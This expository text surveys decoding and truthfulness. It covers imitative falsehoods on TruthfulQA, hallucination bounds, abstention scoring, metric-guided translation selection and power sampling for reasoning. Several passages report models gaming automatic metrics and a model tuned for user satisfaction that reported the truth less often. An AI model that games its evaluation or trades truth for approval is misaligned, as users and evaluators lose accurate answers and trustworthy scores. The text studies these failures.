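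## Misconceptions that many writers share

A vote among chess players filters out blunders only if the players make different ones. But people share many false beliefs and repeat them in nearly the same words. A model trained to predict such writing learns the false statement as the likely continuation.

### When the vote goes the wrong way

Suppose 60% of written answers to a question give the same false answer, 30% give the true one, and 10% give a second false answer. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives the true answer 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, this falls to about 20%.

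| Temperature | Common falsehood | Truth | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Sharpening a model's output distribution removes errors peculiar to individuals, as it did in chess, but reinforces errors that many people share. The probabilities don't show which is happening.

Lowering the temperature can first raise and then reduce accuracy on the same question. Suppose 35% of writers share a falsehood, 30% give the truth, and the remaining 35% each make one of 35 different mistakes. A model that matches these proportions gives the true answer 30% of the time at temperature 1 and 42% at temperature 0.5, because the scattered mistakes almost vanish. Its accuracy then falls to 35% at temperature 0.25 and to zero under greedy search.

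Greedy search can produce a falsehood even when most writers know it is false. Myths tend to come in stock phrases, such as "seven years of bad luck" for a broken mirror. If 30% of writers use the stock phrase and the other 70% deny the myth in ten equally common ways, each denial has a probability of only 7%. Greedy search then writes the myth, as long as each denial starts with a different word.

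Selecting answers with a reliable check avoids this problem. In the first example, ten answers drawn at temperature 1 include at least one true answer 97% of the time, and a checker with access to the correct answer can pick it out. A majority vote among the same ten would usually choose the false answer, and so would a human rater who believes it.

### GPT-3 and the broken mirror

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often models repeat common misconceptions. The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The paper defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood under the model's training text.

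When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that fits its training data better should make fewer mistakes like this but repeat popular misconceptions more often.

The researchers built the benchmark by writing questions that some people would answer falsely and testing them on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437, and then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them. GPT-3 therefore repeated misconceptions more often on these questions than in ordinary use.

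The models answered in full sentences under greedy decoding, the setting most likely to produce a widely shared falsehood. Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves. They counted "I have no comment" as true, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. For comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions.

| Who answered | True | Informative | True and informative |
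|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 94% | – | 87% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The larger models were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

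At every model size, about a fifth of the informative answers were true under the default prompt, so the small models looked more truthful mainly because more of their answers were uninformative. In a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't avoid the question, larger models still did worse, but no model did significantly better than guessing.

Two checks support the claim that the models were imitating misconceptions. The researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Larger models were also less truthful in another family, GPT-Neo/J, which the researchers hadn't used to select the questions.

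The "helpful" prompt, which encouraged truthful answers, nearly tripled the share of true answers. Most of the gain came from the model declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points. But a third of the informative answers were true, up from a fifth, so the prompt also changed some of the answers the model did give.

Models copy bugs in code as well as false beliefs. Lin and colleagues mention that GPT-3 models trained on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, learned to write buggy programs. Low temperature has the same limitation with code. It can remove a mistake that few programmers make, but it favours a mistake that most of them make in the same way. Running tests can catch both kinds of mistake.

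### Why newer models do better

Larger models no longer do worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) found that the most capable models often had the highest scores. They introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, and thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably near human level on it, although they had no human score to compare it with.

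Post-training explains part of the change. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, base models score well below chat models that are equally good at other tasks, which suggests that post-training made models more inclined to give true answers. But recent base models also improve with size, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Larger models may be better at recognising a question about a myth and continuing it as a debunker would. If so, the context would give careful writers more weight in the mixture over hidden authors that Kang and colleagues describe.

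Tuning may change which answer a model gives without adding much knowledge. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams, and the model averaged 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer.

The effect of preference tuning on truthfulness depends on what the training rewards. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after tuning. Most of the drop came from the first stage, in which the models learned to imitate example responses.

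*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts it was given, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after the model was tuned for immediate user satisfaction. Other tests suggested that the model could still identify the truth but was less likely to report it. Moving away from imitation therefore doesn't make a model truthful unless the reward favours truth.

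### What a TruthfulQA score means in 2026

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gave eleven models all 817 questions in multiple-choice form. Eight of them scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, including GPT-5.5 (89.0%), Claude 5 Sonnet (89.2%) and the much smaller Mistral 7B (89.1%).

These models' similar scores seem to reflect a ceiling on the benchmark more than equal knowledge of common misconceptions. Disputed reference answers could be one cause. When Lin and colleagues first checked the benchmark, two outside researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though some of these disagreements were probably the outside researchers' mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) also notes wrong or outdated reference answers. Another possible cause is that models have seen the questions in training, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) refers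 to evidence of this.

The answer format can affect a score more than the model does. *TriEval* (2026) tested models on 30 of the questions. Mistral 7B got only 63% right, and Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations where the scoring program required a single letter.

The answer options reveal too much about which one is correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. One rule picks the odd one out, because several of the false options are often paraphrases of one another. Evans and colleagues introduced the two-answer version to remove this shortcut.

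That version gives away the answers in a different way. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length, hedging and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. Negation was the most useful feature, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. They also cite *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small language model trained only on the options reached 83%. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 question pairs on which their classifier gets just 52%.

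High multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence about how often current models repeat myths when they write freely, which is what the 2021 experiment measured. A small test on a specialised subject is less exposed to these problems. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got nine right. But those three models and Llama 3.3 70B all missed the same question, so in a vote among the five models, the correct answer would have received only one vote.

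### False statements that nobody wrote

Imitation can also produce falsehoods that aren't in the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that this happens even when every training document is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof relies on calibration. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it makes with a given probability turn up about that often in natural text. The argument has three steps:

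1. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and divide by the number of documents. This share, known as the Good–Turing estimate, is close to the chance that the next fact someone writes is missing from the training data. If half the facts people write about their lunches are one-offs, about half of the lunch reports still to come will be new.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about half its probability to lunch reports that it has never seen.
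3. The training data doesn't show which unseen reports are true, and there are far more false ones. Nearly all of that half is therefore false.

In its simplest form, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and n is the number of documents. Suppose there are a million documents, half of the facts appear exactly once, and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 49% of the time (0.5 − 0.003 − 0.007).

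The simplified setting has no prompts, and it assumes that documents are drawn independently and contain at most one fact each. It also assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true on average, and that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an assumption like the last one, the correction grows with the training data until the bound is uninformative.

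Kalai and Vempala's result doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear several times in the training data. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of published articles, for example, because most real titles appear in many places. If a model invents them anyway, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts with one correct answer, they prove that

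error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question gets an actual answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration.

Birthdays show why the new version is useful. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the third term of the older bound would be 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound would guarantee nothing unless nearly all birthdays appeared just once in the data. In the new bound, that term is 2/364. With 100 million examples and s = 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must give wrong answers at least 18% of the time. A matching result shows that some calibrated model would have an error rate of about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

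δ measures the error in the total probability a model gives to the responses it considers fairly likely. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. When the total is wrong, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training loss, so a model that can make this adjustment will tend to learn it.

A model that perfectly copied an error-free distribution would make no mistakes, because it would give false statements zero probability. But training it would take an impossibly large amount of data, since it would have to learn every fact that people might write. A model that only repeated its training documents would also make no mistakes, but it would be badly calibrated because people keep writing new facts. Errors arise when a model matches how often people state new facts but hasn't learned those facts.

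### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which are trained to match human text. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it matches human text very poorly. They give the example of a system that avoids hallucination by using a database of known answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

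Decoding can sometimes reduce errors about facts a model hasn't learned, but it doesn't help with shared misconceptions. Suppose a model hasn't learned someone's birthday and gives "I don't know" a probability of 30%, with the rest spread evenly over 365 dates. At temperature 1, it outputs a wrong date almost 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it produces "I don't know" more than 98% of the time, and under greedy search it always does, because "I don't know" is far more probable than any single date.

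People who don't know a fact seldom write a sentence saying so. Suppose a model trained on their text is asked for someone's birthday, and it gives "I don't know" a probability of only 0.1% and spreads the rest evenly over the year. Each date would then have about 0.27%, and greedy search would name a date that is almost certainly wrong. Developers have to use prompts or further training to make the model abstain.

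The usual way of grading models discourages them from saying "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so abstaining is better.

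*TruthRL* (2025) applied a similar idea in training, using reinforcement learning with a three-way reward that scores abstentions differently from wrong answers. Its method had the fewest hallucinations and the highest overall accuracy of those compared.

Şenol tried to get the same behaviour from prompts alone. The model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if its average confidence is at least 0.9. The table compares this with ordinary step-by-step prompting on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and on 300 factual questions from Natural Questions. The Natural Questions test used five of the eleven models.

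| Test and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, step by step | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA, confidence check | 78.6% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Natural Questions, step by step | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Natural Questions, confidence check | 55.6% | 27.4% | 17.0% |

On Natural Questions, the check removed about 14 percentage points of wrong answers and about 3 points of right ones. On TruthfulQA, it removed about 4 points of wrong answers and about 8 points of right ones. The models had made three times as many mistakes on Natural Questions, so declining to answer there was much more likely to prevent one.

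## Translation when human references are not the best available

Selecting answers with a reliable check can remove even the errors that most writers share, but few kinds of writing have such a check. Translation has a partial substitute in neural metrics, which are models that researchers have trained on years of human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. A decoder can search for the translation with the best predicted rating, and people can then judge whether it is actually better. Annotators also grade professional translators' work alongside machine output, which provides a human baseline.

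### Choosing among candidates

The simplest method is best-of-N reranking, which here keeps the candidate that a metric scores highest against the source text. (Ranking the candidates by the translation model's own likelihood would be a kind of sharpening instead.)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, compares the candidates with one another. It uses a utility function u(h, r), which measures how good translation h would be if r were the correct one. From a set C of N candidates, the decoder keeps the h with the highest average utility:

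score(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ u(h, r), summed over every other candidate r in C

The candidates are random samples from the model, so this average estimates how well h would score if the correct translation were also sampled from the model.

Suppose a model translates the French "Il pleut des cordes", which means that it is raining hard, and draws three candidates with these utilities:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
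|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It is pouring with rain" | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B: "It's raining heavily" | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C: "It is raining ropes" | 0.4 | 0.5 | – | 0.45 |

MBR chooses B. If the utility were 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, MBR would be a majority vote. But two sampled translations of a long sentence are rarely identical, so MBR uses a graded utility, which lets similar translations raise each other's scores.

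Like a vote, MBR can also favor a wrong translation when most of the candidates share the same error. If A were instead a second literal translation, "It is raining cords", that scored 0.8 against C and 0.5 against B, the two literal translations would average 0.65 each and the correct one only 0.5.

### What people thought of the chosen translations

Speech recognition and older translation systems used MBR before Eikema and Aziz brought it to neural translation in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Freitag and colleagues then used neural metrics as the utility function in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021). Human raters in Freitag's early studies preferred the MBR translations to those from greedy search but rated the human references higher than both.

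Three years later, neither result held up. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used many metrics to select among them. The table shows how three of these metrics scored the resulting translations. Lower scores are better for MetricX, which predicts errors, and higher scores are better for the other two.

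| Selection | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy search) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 |
| MBR with COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 |

Translations selected with a metric scored best on that same metric. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Although selecting with MetricX had more than halved the predicted errors, the raters generally found translations chosen with a single metric no better than greedy ones. For Chinese to English, they found the MetricX choices significantly worse than the greedy translations.

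In one example of what went wrong, a customer in a Chinese text asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies "not yet", adding that it can go out in the afternoon. Greedy search translated this correctly. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. That version reads smoothly, and MetricX predicted fewer errors for it than for the greedy translation (0.26 against 0.66), but the human rater gave it ten penalty points for accuracy.

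Kovacs and colleagues think earlier gains came mostly from fluency and style. Newer models already write fluently, so selection improves these less, and the accuracy it loses matters more.

Selecting with one metric and evaluating with another did not avoid this bias here, though researchers had often assumed it would. People rated the translations chosen with MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference, below the greedy translations, but six other neural metrics scored them above the greedy ones. Developers train these metrics on similar human ratings, so the metrics can share the same flaws.

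Selecting with several metrics worked better. The best method ranked the 128 candidates under each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. People rated its translations significantly better than greedy ones (p < 0.001). In the shipping example, the false translation had scored low on two other metrics, so the combination avoided it. Only one person rated each translation, which makes the smaller differences uncertain.

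Both greedy search and this combined method were also rated higher than the human references in all six language pairs. If these ratings are right, a model trained to imitate such references is learning from translations worse than its own.

### References as a ceiling

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, had made the same argument about training. Developers usually fine-tune a translation model to imitate human references, so it also learns their omissions and mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the human reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while translations by two models spell out that the CEP is a Provisional Electoral Council.

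To find out how common this was, they compared human translations from FLORES-200, a respected dataset, with the output of ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They scored every translation with two metrics that need no reference. The table shows how often each model's translation scored higher than the human one.

| Direction and model | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
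|---|---|---|
| Into English, ALMA-13B-LoRA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English, GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| From English, ALMA-13B-LoRA | 42% | 35% |
| From English, GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

The ceiling isn't absolute, since ALMA-13B-LoRA learned from human translations and still outscored the references on most sentences translated into English. As in chess, part of the explanation may be that the model's most likely output leaves out individual translators' mistakes. The metrics may also be biased towards the way machines translate.

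Contrastive preference optimisation replaces imitation of the reference with a comparison. For each source sentence x, Xu and colleagues collected three translations, one each from the reference, GPT-4 and ALMA. The two metrics scored all three. The translation with the highest average became the preferred one, y_w, the lowest became the rejected one, y_l, and the researchers discarded the third. The model π then learns by minimising

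loss = −log σ(β · [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)]) − log π(y_w | x)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The first term is 0.69 when the model assigns both translations the same probability, and falls to 0.31 when the preferred one is about 22,000 times as likely. This term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the model could reduce it while making both translations improbable. The second term prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the preferred translation.

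Training the resulting model, ALMA-13B-R, used only about 22,000 sentence pairs and updated parameters equal in number to 0.1% of the model's total. The table gives average CometKiwi scores on competition test sets.

| Translation | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| The same, fine-tuned on preferred translations only | 82.4 | 82.0 |
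| ALMA-13B-R | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 82.6 |

Imitating better examples helped a little in one translation direction and not at all in the other, so most of the gain in translating from English came from learning which translations to avoid. The rejected translations had to be nearly right. When the researchers used artificially scrambled sentences instead, the score for translating from English reached only 83.1.

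These results are open to doubt because the metrics that chose the training examples also graded the model. Xu and colleagues retrained it with examples chosen by only one of the two metrics and found similar gains on both, and on a third, unrelated metric. They also argue that raising the scores without real improvement must be hard, because the other training methods they tried had failed to raise them. But a more effective training method may just be better at exploiting a metric, and Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics can share the same errors.

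Human ratings are more convincing. Four bilingual speakers scored 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6. The average score was 4.86 for ALMA-13B-LoRA and 5.16 for ALMA-13B-R. The new model was better on 37.5% of sentences and worse on 22.2%. The raters didn't score the references, so these ratings show an improvement over the original model but not over human translators.

### Human translators in the rankings

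The best evidence on whether machine translations can beat human references comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition where annotators grade human translations alongside the systems' output. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at the WMT evaluations in which annotators marked and classified every error. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. For English to German in 2024, two references placed sixth and ninth out of 19. Across all three years, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair.

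The 2025 competition covered more languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. The table shows the average scores out of 100 that human raters gave to human translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT in six pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used metrics as a training signal.

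| Language pair | Human translators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |

Whether imitating human translators would limit a system's quality depends on the language. A system that imitated them perfectly would have scored about ten points higher than Gemini in Icelandic and about 13 points lower in Russian.

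These scores don't measure everything a good translator does. Annotators mark errors first and then give a score, which can favour a correct but flat translation. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why fiction, surprisingly, received the highest scores. They also caution that the human translations were edited less than published ones, and that annotators' tastes may affect the results.

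For Serbian, a researcher re-examined 40 documents and marked both errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages. About 4.2% of the words in the human translation were in idiomatic passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini and about 1% or less for most other systems. Gemini still did better overall because it made fewer errors.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that human translation from scratch returned to first place in the 2026 ratings, with the highest average score. Human editing of machine output ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. This order is approximate, because the human translators covered only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis and annotators saw different passages from different systems.

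Human translators may have led because most of the documents came with a video or screenshot, which annotators used to judge the translations. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on the others. Human translators scored about the same on spoken documents (83.4) as on the rest (83.8). The two comparisons cover different documents, but they suggest that human translators had the advantage where the text alone wasn't enough.

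### Systems that learned the metric

Shy-hunyuan-MT shows how far metric scores and human judgement can diverge. Its training rewarded high scores from XCOMET-XXL and a language model judge. Automatic metrics then ranked it first in 15 of the 16 language pairs, including all six in the table. The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR.

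The most extreme case is Egyptian Arabic, where human annotators gave the metrics' top-ranked system 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics would probably miss because they usually don't receive the name of the target language. Yet annotators scored the same system, which was trained on metrics, above the human translators on average in seven of the 15 language pairs.

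Kanojia and colleagues ran into a similar problem with best-of-N. Ten of the language pairs in 2026 had no human reference, so they collected 26 candidate translations per document from seven models and used metrics to choose substitutes. Their first selector combined the rankings of two metrics. A language-identification program flagged 154 of its 3,277 choices as the wrong language, nine of them mistakenly. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, almost always fluent Russian.

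Comparing the top three candidates with each other, as MBR does, reduced the number of translations in the wrong language only to 87, because several candidates could be in the same wrong language. Subtracting a penalty from a candidate's score whenever the program detected the wrong language removed every case. The penalty was larger when the program was more confident.

The human ratings revealed a less visible problem. When the selector kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, people scored it within about two points of the six strongest systems in the competition. When it kept one from a smaller open model, the score was 14 to 17 points behind. MetricX had rated TranslateGemma, an open translation model, the best of the seven, but human annotators gave the documents it supplied an average of only 54, compared with 81 for Gemini's. Choosing the best of 26 candidates by metric therefore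 gave worse translations than using Gemini for everything would have.

Kanojia and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same family of metrics that the selector uses. The selector can then favor translations from models that overfit to those metrics during training.

Another reason is that metrics are better at recognising bad translations than at ranking good ones, and best-of-N chooses among the top candidates. On the 2025 data, the three metrics agreed with human raters about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Among the translations that people liked best, MetricX scores correlated with human scores at 0.50, but CometKiwi scores did so at just 0.07.

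Metrics can also fail to penalize a wrong name. Kim and colleagues kept a translation fixed and replaced a name in the reference with another, for example "Vicente Siso" with "Pablo Picasso". The translation's score should have fallen, but it rose in 23% of cases with MetricX and 27% with XCOMET. MBR uses the other candidates as references, so a wrong name may lower a candidate's score only slightly.

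Drawing more candidates doesn't solve this. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that larger pools generally improve translations but also give the decoder more chances to exploit quirks of the metric. The same overfitting appeared in every MBR variant tested, and in summarisation.

Combining metrics worked for Kovacs and colleagues but didn't help Kanojia and colleagues. On the 2025 data, a weighted mix of three metrics agreed slightly less with the human ranking of systems than MetricX alone did (0.26 against 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the three metrics came from the same family, so they were less likely to correct each other's errors.

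Some developers use large language models to judge translations. Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate its own translation model because XCOMET and MetricX no longer tracked human ratings well, according to *North Small Translate* (2026). *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a decoder that uses such a judge. The model translates a text and is then told to translate it again "to make it better", and the judge compares the candidates in pairs. For the same amount of computation, this gave better translations than drawing candidates independently and reranking them. UvA-MT was among the six strongest systems that Kanojia and colleagues used for comparison.

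A language model used as a judge can also be biased, including toward its own output. Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward included a language model judge, and the system still ranked much lower in human evaluation than on automatic metrics.

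## Mathematical reasoning from sharpened sampling

Unlike translations, mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so researchers can measure exactly how often a decoder is right. Since 2025, several groups have used such problems to study decoders that use no judge during generation, only the model's own probability for a whole solution. Searches that maximised this same probability produced loops and empty translations.

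### Raising a whole text to a power

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to a complete text x. The power distribution gives each text a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z

Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed this distribution as a target for reasoning problems. They say it is commonly mistaken for sampling at temperature 1/α. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each next token to the power α, one position at a time, while the power distribution raises the probability of the whole text to that power.

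The table shows how temperature 0.5 differs from the power distribution at α = 2 for a model that writes only two-letter texts. The model gives "ab" a probability of 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" 0.28 each.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Starts with b | 56% | 62% | 45% |

Low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first letter, 0.44 for "a" and 0.56 for "b", so it favours "b". The power distribution squares the probabilities of the three whole texts. That gives 0.194 for the text that starts with "a" and a total of 0.157 for the two that start with "b", so it favours "a".

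Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the relationship exactly. The power distribution chooses the next token y in proportion to

p(y)^α · Σ p(rest | y)^α

where the sum runs over every way the text could continue after y. The left-hand factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The sum is 1 after "a", which has a single continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "b". It penalises tokens that lead to an uncertain future, much as EPIC does with a positive α. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the gap between the two methods depends entirely on how spread out the continuations are. No rule that looks only at the next token's probability can therefore reproduce the power distribution.

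Karan and Du expect this foresight to help with reasoning because a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. A step may be likely on its own but lead only to continuations to which the model assigns low probability.

But continuations can also spread out because they word the same answer differently, which is harmless. Suppose "ab" is a wrong answer, and "ba" and "bb" are two wordings of the right one. The model is then right 56% of the time at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 0.5, but only 45% under the power distribution.

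### Sampling by rewriting

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. With their settings, α is 4 and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the response so far.
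3. Rewrite everything from that position to the end of the block, again at temperature 0.25.
4. Keep the new version with probability A, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then start the next block.

The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The q terms correct for the fact that the rewriting step proposes some texts more often than others. If the rewrites came from the model at temperature 1, the ratio would simplify to (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). At α = 4, the procedure would always accept a more probable version, and would accept a version half as probable as the old one with probability 1/8.

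With enough repetitions, the algorithm is guaranteed to sample from the power distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Karan and Du found that accuracy stopped improving after about ten repetitions per block. At that setting, generating a typical answer to a mathematics problem takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Later samplers are faster. Ji and colleagues generate a few continuations for each promising next token and use them to estimate the sum in their formula, which cuts the running time by more than a factor of ten. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep the rewriting but concentrate it where the model is uncertain. In programs, 56.7% of blocks contain no uncertain places. Their sampler skips these blocks and runs up to 12.6 times faster than the original.

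### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning for reasoning. GRPO generates several solutions to each training problem and raises the probability of those that score better than the rest of the group. They used GRPO to train each model on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested one answer per question on three benchmarks. These were MATH500 (500 problems from the same collection), HumanEval (164 programming tasks), and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage correct for two of their three models.

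| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, temperature 1 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
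| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by more than 20 points without any training. Low temperature alone accounted for 13 of those points. Training with GRPO on mathematics still gave better results in that subject, but power sampling solved about ten more of the programming tasks. The third model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed the same pattern, scoring 74.8% on MATH500 with power sampling and 78.5% with GRPO.

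Sharpened sampling's largest lead over GRPO, almost 60 points for Phi on HumanEval, owes more to GRPO's poor result than to the strength of the sampling method. GRPO barely changed Phi's mathematics score and made its programming worse. In one task, the trained model had to find strings that start with a given prefix, and it wrote code that looked for the prefix twice in a row.

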